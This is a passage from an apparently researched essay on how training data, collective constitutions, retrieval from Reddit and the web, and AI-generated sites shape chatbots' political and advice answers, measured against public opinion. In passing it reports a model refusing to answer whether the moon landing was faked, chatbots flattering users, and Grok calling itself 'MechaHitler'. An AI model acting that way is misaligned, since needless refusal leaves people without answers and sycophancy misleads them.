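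The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two opinion groups, one with nearly two-thirds of them. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, about 72% of all participants would support the statement, but its score would be only 0.36. To be included, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% support in both groups. The researchers also merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it.

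They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's standard set. The Elo ratings are based on head-to-head choices by human raters and have a margin of about 9 points either way.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems solved correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
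| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in harmlessness was barely significant, and a lead of 22 points means winning only about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which the public's principles had emphasised. It was also more willing to answer some contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

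The public model's answers to opinion surveys, however, were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality. A representative panel can therefore ask for a model whose answers don't resemble the panel's own.

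*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives minorities some protection, since a small group that strongly disagrees can block a principle, but only if it is identified as a group in the analysis. People scattered across both groups can still lose every vote. The high threshold also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had tested how far a model follows each principle in its constitution, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this.

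For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used a panel to check its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. No participant could therefore review more than four times as many prompts as another, compared with 36 times in the earlier example. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

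OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. Its rankings could therefore have agreed with people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

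Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. Panel members had an equal say with one another, but OpenAI alone chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. It did not report any measured change in a model's behaviour.

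In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same panel's reasons as well as its rankings. They collected about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. To score an answer, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore got twice the weight of one with the same average rating but a single rater. Multiplying by the number of raters instead would have given it 16 times the weight.

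The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the panel's dominant perspectives. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion for giving relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the short version contains neither.

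## Live platform posts in AI answers

Even if a developer perfectly balanced a model's training text and its raters, the chatbot could still repeat the views of vocal users, because many chatbots search the web or a platform before they answer. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, selects passages from the results, and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Only a few passages fit into an answer, so its content depends heavily on which ones the system selects.

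In the example of 100 people where seven of the ten heavy posters hold +3 and three hold −3, the positive side has 52% of the people and 66% of the posts. Suppose a chatbot reads five posts and reports the majority view. Whatever its training, it will report a positive majority about 78% of the time if it picks the posts at random, and about 54% of the time if it picks five people at random and reads one post from each.

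### How Reddit's own AI search chooses comments

Real systems don't pick posts at random. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how they pick them, from an audit of Reddit Answers. This is Reddit's own AI search tool, which searches posts and comments across the site and writes a single answer with quotations and links.

The researchers chose 20 communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were smaller, with a median of 210,000. From each community they took 500 real posts and had a language model shorten each one into a question that someone might type into a search box. They put all 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times, with about five hours between runs. They then downloaded the full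 threads behind the 30,000 answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, so they could compare the comments that Reddit Answers used with those it didn't.

Repeated runs of the same question often retrieved different posts. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from the large communities, and only 25% of the time for questions from the smaller ones. When two runs on a large community's question retrieved the same posts, the answers were almost identical in 90% of cases. When the posts differed, the answers were almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. The writing step therefore adds very little variation, and a better writing model could not recover a view that the search had missed.

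A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and fewer than one in five of the retrieved posts came from the community where the question was posted. For questions from the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. The study's design may explain some of this, because the model that shortened the posts removed details such as nationality unless they were essential. A question from r/UKJobs might no longer have looked British.

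Goyal and colleagues also checked whether Reddit Answers found the post each question was written from. It found that post for 36% of questions from the large communities and 43% from the smaller ones, and it found highly voted posts more often. The retrieved posts were usually less similar to the question than the original post was, which the researchers take as a sign that the system does not go outside a community just to find better matches. I give this comparison less weight because a question written from a post will naturally resemble it. It is fairer to compare the retrieved posts with each other, and those from the question's own community were only marginally more similar to the question than those from elsewhere.

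Within the threads, Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent.

| Measure | Comments used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median score percentile within the thread | 0.91 | 0.45 for comments passed over |
| Replies directly to the opening post | 92% | 53% of all comments |
| Median time after the opening post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours for comments passed over |
| Score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% of all comments |

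These traits tend to occur together, since an early reply to the opening post has more time and more readers to collect votes. The researchers separated them with a statistical model that compared comments only with others in the same thread. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's score percentile multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, more than the same rise in any other measured trait. Replying directly to the opening post nearly doubled the odds, and longer comments and those with links were also more likely to be selected.

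Comments that answer the question well might attract more votes, in which case the system would be right to choose them. The audit could not measure how well a comment answered the question. The researchers did repeat the analysis using only direct replies to the opening post, which excludes most side conversations, and the effect of votes hardly changed (2.86). Side conversations are therefore unlikely to explain the preference for popular comments, but answer quality may still explain some of it.

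### Formal advice and personal experience

The wording of comments also affected their odds of selection. A rise of one standard deviation in formality increased the odds by 49%. A similar rise in experiential voice, which combines words such as "I" and "my", the past tense, and words for feelings and perceptions, reduced the odds by 21%. Comments that told people what they should or must do had a slight advantage.

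Reddit's voters also favour formal comments and disfavour personal ones, so the system could be inheriting these preferences from comment scores. Goyal and colleagues estimate that votes, position and timing account for 37% of the disadvantage of experiential comments. The rest of the disadvantage remained when they compared equally visible comments.

The writing step removed more of the personal voice. In a comparison of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an answer that changes "I disputed the charge" to "one user disputed the charge" loses the "I" but keeps the experience. But use of the past tense also fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that the answers often turned people's experiences into general advice.

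A reader then can't easily tell whether advice rests on one person's experience or twenty people's, and it may not rest on the comments at all. Two automated checkers compared 2,000 claims in the answers with comments from the retrieved threads, and both flagged the same 8.7% of claims as unsupported. The checkers often disagreed (one flagged 29% of claims and the other 11%), so the true rate is uncertain.

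### Visible authors and quarrelsome ones

The comments that Reddit Answers used were about one-sixth as likely as others to carry Reddit's "controversial" flag, which marks comments that attract many votes in both directions. This suggests that Reddit Answers does not favor combative users, though most of the gap probably reflects the flagged comments' lower scores and less prominent positions. After the researchers accounted for these and other traits, flagged comments had only about a quarter lower odds of being selected.

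Toxic comments were as likely to be chosen as others. Voters slightly favored toxic comments, while the system slightly avoided them among equally visible comments, and these effects seem to have cancelled out. The answers were much less toxic than the comments they quoted, with an average score of 0.008 compared with 0.059. Readers of Reddit Answers therefore see less hostility than readers of the threads, but also fewer unpopular opinions, including any that are correct.

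Reddit gives each user a running total of votes, called karma. Users whose comments were selected had roughly twice as much karma as other commenters in the same threads. Among comments of similar length, however, the researchers found no significant link between karma and selection. High-karma users tended to write more visible comments, and visibility made selection more likely. Moderators' comments were somewhat less likely than others to be selected, and those of people who pay for Reddit Premium were much less likely, for reasons the audit does not explain.

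Karma is a poor measure of how much someone posts, since one very popular comment can earn as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. The audit did not count each author's comments, so it can't show whether prolific authors get more than their share of space in the answers. They could get more without any special treatment, because they write more of the comments available for selection. People who are on Reddit all day are also more likely to reply within the first hour or two, when the comments that Reddit Answers later uses tend to appear.

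The 20 communities were for advice and support, and none was mainly about politics. If Reddit Answers treats political threads the same way, it will mostly repeat each community's majority view, and the answer will depend heavily on which communities the search reaches.

### How often other chatbots cite posts

General chatbots can search the whole web, and the independent studies suggest that they cite social media much less than its reputation as a source for AI implies. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. When searching was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched the web for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. The researchers then repeated the test with searching required. Across both tests, only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit, although every question had come from there. The models cited sites such as those of the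 US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic much more often.

That test used OpenAI's interface for developers, which may search differently from ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, instead used the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each one 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that real people had put to AI search tools. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations. The table shows how those citations were divided, and its last column multiplies each share by 23.8% to give the share of all citations.

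| Type of site | Share of citations to the top 25 sites | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 33.0% | 7.9% |
| Wikipedia | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Academic and scientific | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Social media, including Reddit and YouTube | 8.8% | 2.1% |

The 2.1% figure is a minimum because it leaves out social media sites outside the top 25. It also combines four chatbots that may differ considerably, and it includes YouTube, where many videos come from news organisations and other professionals. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because a chatbot can read a page without citing it, and one cited post can shape a whole answer while others support only minor details.

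How much chatbots rely on posts also depends on the question. A health agency can provide the answer to a question about vaccine side effects, but advice on which vacuum cleaner lasts longest will probably come from other owners. Neither study covered shopping, entertainment or local recommendations, where chatbots might rely on posts much more.

### Grok and posts on X

Live posts should matter most for Grok, since its developer, xAI, promotes the chatbot's access to what people are saying on X. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested Grok 4.3 and five other models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 400 questions, in English and Spanish, about voting in ten American states. Some were practical, on matters such as registration and identification, and others contained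 false or misleading claims about elections.

No model, including Grok, cited any links to X. Only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, mainly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Its answers were inaccurate about as often when they cited social media as when they did not.

This is weaker evidence about Grok than it seems. De la Fuente and colleagues reached Grok through an outside service for developers and warn that such connections may behave differently from the consumer apps. The search tool in their test may not have covered X as Grok's own app does. Questions about registration deadlines also have official answers, so there would be little reason to quote posts even with full access to X. A better test would use the app and ask about breaking news or public reactions to it.

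There seems to be no independent count of how often the Grok app uses live posts. If it uses them often, it will be exposed to whatever imbalance X has at that moment. Törnberg's surveys showed that Democratic voters did most of the political posting on X in 2020 and Republican voters did most of it in 2024. A model trained on old posts would keep some of the earlier balance, but one that fetched new posts would reflect the change straight away.

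### How one publisher can fill a gap

Retrieval gives a single source the most influence when hardly anyone else has written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. The Ballot Brief, the small website that turned up in so many election answers, filled a void of this kind.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes how the Washington Post found the website, The Ballot Brief. The Post worked with Promptwatch, a data firm, to test chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. It gave each chatbot an address in every American county, about 3,100 in all, and asked for a voter's guide listing every race and the candidates' positions on the biggest issues. The Ballot Brief was the most cited source for both ChatGPT and Copilot.

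The site's founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, had used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates, and he hoped that chatbots would read them. There is little else to find about many local candidates, so a site with a page on each of them can appear in searches across the country even if it doesn't beat established sources on every race.

Ballotpedia, a long-established election site with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings, which may have contributed. The site lifted the block only in October 2026. Official sites were no substitute, because election offices explain how to vote but don't usually summarise candidates' views. Chatbots also didn't always direct people to official sites for questions those sites do answer. In States United's *AI and Elections*, ChatGPT mentioned a state's election site in 39.4% of responses and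 Google's AI did so in 55.6%.

The Post found many mistakes on the Ballot Brief. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. The site also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one. In a companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Post reports that chatbots' errors often came from websites that appeared to have been made with help from AI.

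These are errors of fact, and the Post did not report testing whether the site favours one party. Werdmuller points out that Ezrick was previously chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right. That is a reason to run such a test, but it does not show what the result would be. Whether or not this site favours a party, a publisher with a political aim could use the same method.

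AI also makes this kind of influence much easier. A vocal Reddit user has to write every comment, while Ezrick's agents did most of the work for him. According to Duncan and Schaul, the Post found that chatbots regularly cited two other new sites of the same kind.

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the pattern extends beyond elections. They ran 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Of the flagged pages, 97% were on sites outside the 25 most cited. The true share of AI-generated pages could be higher, since Pangram missed 31% of articles in a test on sites known for publishing AI-generated text. Some AI-generated pages may be accurate and useful, but the number of pages is no longer a good measure of how many people hold a view or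 know about a subject.

### Changes that users can't see

After the Post showed its results to OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief fell from 22% of answers to 4%. Claude, by contrast, relied on voter guides from established nonprofits in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, and Anthropic did not explain the change. Users of either chatbot had no easy way to notice that its sources had shifted.

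*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) argues that routine decisions of this kind now shape what the public learns, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. One of its examples is Reddit. Analytics firms reported sudden, steep falls in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit in September 2025 and again in August 2026. OpenAI announced neither. Some analysts blamed the first on a small change to Google's search, which had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 results at once, while others thought OpenAI had deliberately rebalanced its sources. The firms sell advice on appearing in chatbots' answers, so their exact figures deserve caution, but an outsider would struggle to explain the two falls even with perfect counts.

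Another example is Grokipedia, an AI-written and AI-edited encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. It appears to have stopped updating its articles on April 24, 2026. More than 13,000 user corrections were still waiting for review in August, yet other chatbots continued to cite it. Wikipedia has errors too, but anyone can see when its editors last changed a page and what they argued about.

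Klonick and DiResta concede that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias also chose what to include, but argue that readers could at least see who was choosing. I find this a persuasive case for disclosure, but it doesn't establish that the hidden changes make answers less representative. If ChatGPT stops citing Reddit, its answers may lose the experiences of ordinary people, but they also lose the influence of Reddit's most active users. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare the content of answers before and after such a change, not just count citations.

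The changes also limit how long any measurement stays accurate. Unlike a skew in training text, which lasts as long as the model does, a skew in retrieval can appear or disappear within a week.

### Searching for different views

Because a retrieval system chooses its passages afresh for each question, developers can change what it looks for without retraining the model that writes the answer. One established method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time and penalises those that resemble passages it has already picked. Each remaining passage gets the score:

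w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity to the closest passage already picked

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the system considers only relevance, and lower values favour variety.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to pay off a mortgage early, and the search finds five comments, but the system has room for three. A, B and C all advise paying it off and have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. D recommends investing the money instead and scores 0.70, and E suggests keeping it for emergencies and scores 0.60. Any two of A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3.

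| Weight on relevance (w) | Comments picked | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | A, D, B | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | A, D, E | 0.73 |

Including the first alternative lowers relevance slightly, and including the second lowers it more. Whether the loss matters depends on the question. Someone deciding what to do with their savings probably gains more from D than from a third comment that agrees with A, while someone asking for the boiling point of water gains nothing from variety.

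The method can lose disagreement because similarity scores mostly reflect subject and wording. For example, the system could reject "Don't pay off the mortgage first" as a repeat of "Pay off the mortgage first". To preserve disagreement, it would also have to judge which position each comment takes.

If 95 commenters advise one thing and five advise another, an AI answer that quotes each side once could make the five look like half of the community. Stating the numbers would help, but counting comments would again give more weight to people who post often, unless the system counts each author only once.

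Goyal and colleagues recommend that Reddit train a retrieval model to favor results that match the question well, cover substantially different perspectives, come from a range of communities, and include useful comments that few people have noticed. They also suggest showing readers which communities an answer draws on and letting them choose between a broad search and a single community. They did not build or test such a system, so it is unknown how much relevance it would lose on real questions.

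Searching more of Reddit would still reach only people who post. When asked what the public thinks, a chatbot could also fetch a good opinion poll, which would include people who never post.

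## How models' political answers compare with public opinion

Post-training and retrieval can both change what a model takes from its training text, so researchers can't tell from the text alone whether a finished chatbot sounds like a platform's most vocal users. They have to ask it questions. Many use questions from opinion polls because samples of the public have already answered them.

### Scoring a model against a poll

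In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of the Pew Research Center's American polls. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) instead of collecting thousands of answers. They treated a 30% probability of A like 30% of a population choosing A, and compared refusals separately.

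The score for each question is:

1 − WD / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option counts as 0.1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is its average across questions. Because the order of the options matters, if everyone in a poll says "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

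The score measures how far a model's answers are from the public's, but not how they differ. Suppose the public splits evenly across four options, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

| Answers across the four options | Score | Share at the two ends | Difference from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 (the public) | 1.00 | 50% | None |
| 10/40/40/10 | 0.90 | 20% | Too central |
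| 40/10/10/40 | 0.90 | 80% | Too polarised |
| 35/25/25/15 | 0.90 | 50% | Leans towards opposition |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.67 | 0% | Always gives one mild answer |

Changing the public's answers to 10/40/40/10 means moving 15% of all answers inward by one option from each end. The total distance is 0.30, so the score is 1 − 0.30/3, or 0.90. The polarised model needs the same moves in reverse. The leaning model needs 10% of answers to move three options, from one end to the other, which is also a distance of 0.30. A model that had picked up the extreme views of a forum's heaviest posters might answer 40/10/10/40 and a very cautious one 10/40/40/10, but both would score 0.90.

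Other distance measures don't solve this. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, and an average of the two measures. When the public is evenly split, the Jensen–Shannon distance is also the same for the central and the polarised model, because they have the same four percentages in a different order. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) notes that middling values are hard to interpret without a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues provided one by scoring groups of people against each other.

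### What the first tests found

Each of 60 demographic groups gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any of the nine models from 2023 did. Most models gave answers about as far from the public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are from Republicans'.

These scores compare two OpenAI models with people of different ideologies. The model davinci had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-003 had also been post-trained.

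| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model text-davinci-003 matched every group less well than davinci did, including liberals. The drop was smallest for liberals, so they became its closest group. OpenAI had published too little about its models to show that post-training was the only difference between the two.

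The lower scores came largely from a loss of variety in the model's answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues then exaggerated each group's answers so that almost everyone in the group appeared to hold its most common view. On contentious topics, the model's answers seemed to converge on these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates, a result the researchers called close to a caricature.

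The pretrained models may have scored well because they were partly guessing. A model that doesn't understand a question and spreads its probability evenly across four answers would score 0.90 against a public split 10/40/40/10. The pretrained model ada had the highest score with every ideological and income group, but it was the only model that didn't come closer to a group's answers when told to answer as a member of that group. Both results would make sense if ada was partly guessing. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that models without post-training did not answer political questions consistently.

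The liberal lean didn't extend to every topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. All nine models matched some groups poorly, among them widowed people, frequent churchgoers and people aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of OpenAI's raters were in that age group, according to the company's published figures.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys and scored its similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and that country's. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South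 American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most like those of speakers of those languages.

This model also tended to put most of its probability on one answer where people disagreed. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Unlike Santurkar's team, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. They tested only one family of models, so neither result establishes how much post-training matters in general.

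### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

The strongest evidence that current chatbots do not sound like the most vocal users comes from *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by Financial Times data journalist John Burn-Murdoch, published on March 28, 2026. The article first compared people who post on social media with the whole American population, using the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. The radical left and the radical right were both over-represented among posters. Posters were also more likely than other people to believe that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

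Burn-Murdoch then tested the most widely used chatbots on 61 topics from the same survey. According to Hvylya, a news site that summarised the experiment, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of the simulated users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

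On average, every chatbot moved people at the extremes towards more moderate positions. Grok moved users towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them about equally strongly towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with the conspiracy theories that posters disproportionately believed.

Supporters of this view say chatbots might behave so differently from the people who write much of their training text partly because chatbots draw on expert sources. The citation studies described earlier did find more links to government sites and Wikipedia than to social media. The philosopher Dan Williams coined the word "technocratising" for this effect, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He adds that people may accept expert opinion more easily from a chatbot because it doesn't threaten their status the way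 a human expert can.

Post-training could matter too, since it lets developers discourage abuse and falsehoods common in pretraining text. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* calls it the main determinant of models' political orientation. OLMo 3 is evidence against this, because its stances already closely tracked its pretraining text before any post-training.

Burn-Murdoch argues that AI companies compete on accuracy and can be held liable for harmful answers, while social platforms profit from attention. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, points to lawyers, bankers and consultants, whose employers pay for chatbots and need them to be right. But Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, note that OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users in February 2026. They expect advertising to reward whatever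 keeps people talking, including flattery and agreement with their political grievances. Their prediction weakens any argument that commercial pressure will keep chatbots moderate, though it doesn't show that the ones Burn-Murdoch tested were polarising.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), called the analysis "at best, questionable". His main target was the way Burn-Murdoch estimated how conversations change opinions. According to Rosen-Birch, the calculation gave 80% of the weight to the simulated user's first position and 20% to the chatbot's reply:

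new view = 0.8 × user's view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

The table applies this formula to a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). In the last column, the chatbot is sycophantic and replies with a view halfway between −1 and the user's own.

| User's first view | Chatbot always at −1 | Chatbot always at −3 | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.8 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
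| +3 | +2.2 | +1.8 | +2.6 |

A chatbot shrinks the range of views from 6 points to 4.8 whether it is moderate or always takes the most extreme position available, so convergence is partly built into the formula. But people at both ends move inward only if the chatbots' replies fall between the two ends, so Burn-Murdoch's result is some evidence of where the chatbots stand.

The 20% movement is an assumption. Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade people, so ordinary conversations would probably have a smaller effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also argues that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to achieve with AI at scale, and that most people will keep reading little political news.

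From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) asks why opinions in Burn-Murdoch's charts remained almost as divided after the conversations as before, and suggests sycophancy as a reason. But the same assumption, that four-fifths of each final view is the user's own, accounts for this. The charts would still look divided even if every chatbot gave everyone the same centrist answer.

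Users' views also converge less when liberals and conservatives use different chatbots. Suppose liberals at −2 talk to a chatbot at −1, conservatives at +2 talk to one at +1, and each user moves a fifth of the way toward their chatbot's position. The gap between the two groups falls from 4 points to 3.6. If they all used the same chatbot, it would fall to 3.2.

Rosen-Birch also objects that arguing with a language model doesn't show how arguing with a person would go. The next section covers how well models stand in for people, but two experiments with real participants bear directly on Burn-Murdoch's claim. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans had short conversations with chatbots. When a chatbot defied partisan expectations, the gap narrowed between how warmly participants felt towards their own party's supporters and how warmly they felt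 towards the other party's. When the chatbot shared a participant's party but disagreed with them, the gap narrowed mainly because participants felt less warm towards their own side. Participants' views on the issues hardly changed.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that talking to an AI did not generally narrow this gap. People who argued for their own side moved further towards the other side with an AI partner than without one, but the AI made no clear difference for people who had to argue against their own view. These conversations were structured exercises, so they don't show what happens when someone casually asks ChatGPT about immigration, but they give little reason to expect a uniform 20% shift.

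The objection about simulated users is weaker when applied to the chatbots' replies. A chatbot can give a moderate reply to a person or a program, provided that the program's messages resemble what real users write. Rosen-Birch also says that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, but according to Hvylya, chatbots still directed hardliners away from extreme beliefs when they knew the user's politics. A few simulated exchanges may still underestimate how agreeable a chatbot becomes over months of conversation with the same person.

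### What counts as the centre

A better objection comes from the blog post, whose author concluded after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch that the survey questions had been chosen to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, so the far left of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position. If so, someone could reach the end of the scale by agreeing with their party on every question, without holding a radical opinion on any. A "moderating" chatbot might just take the other party's side more often than a loyal voter does. That would still distinguish the chatbot from the most partisan posters, but wouldn't show that it avoids radical positions.

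An accurate average over 61 topics can also hide rare extreme answers. Rosen-Birch doubts that "centre-right" is a fair description of Grok, which once called itself "MechaHitler".

Some critics complain that the moderation thesis distracts from chatbots' political lean. Burn-Murdoch did report each chatbot's lean, though not in his headline. A chatbot can moderate both extremes and still favour one side. In the table above, the chatbot at −1 moves a user on the far right by 0.8 points and a user on the far left by only 0.4, and it shifts a user at the exact centre to the left.

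### Political leanings in the tests of 2026

The Washington Post tested for political lean more directly. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen questions from an academic study to the models behind several chatbots, with a limit of 30 words per answer, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post asked every question five times to check that the results were stable.

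OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It supported single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing presidents by popular vote. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided. Google's gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab promotes as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

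OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit makes it harder to present both sides, but Google's model did so under the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the differences between models.

These results fit Burn-Murdoch's better than they seem to. The Post counted only which side an argument supported, so a model slightly left of centre on every question would get the same result as one on the far left. The test also didn't compare most answers with polls, so it can't show how often a model took a minority position. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models did so on the death penalty, which they opposed although most Americans support it.

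Google's model gave arguments both for and against using the US military to conquer territory for resources. No other model argued for conquest. This even-handedness isn't the same as representativeness either, because giving two positions equal space doesn't show how many people hold each one.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) measured how far models leaned and in which direction. It had eight models take part in 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Claude, for example, averaged 24.79 with a standard deviation of 12.98, so its scores were usually left of centre but rarely near +100. Grok averaged −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as most other models'.

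That instability may be why researchers disagree about Grok. Burn-Murdoch placed it on the centre-right, while Schaul found that it gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model did, but gave left-leaning answers even more often. The result probably depends on the questions and the version of the model. The other models lean more consistently in one direction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger post-trained models tend towards the economic left and towards personal freedom, though it cautions that small scores may reflect weak answers more than firm positions.

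### Advice on how to vote

Recommending a party is a harder test for a chatbot than answering a poll because it has to choose a single party, so a slight preference can decide a large share of its recommendations.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes a study of leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, around Denmark's 2026 election. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues asked the models to respond to statements from questionnaires that Danish candidates had answered. All the models came out at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

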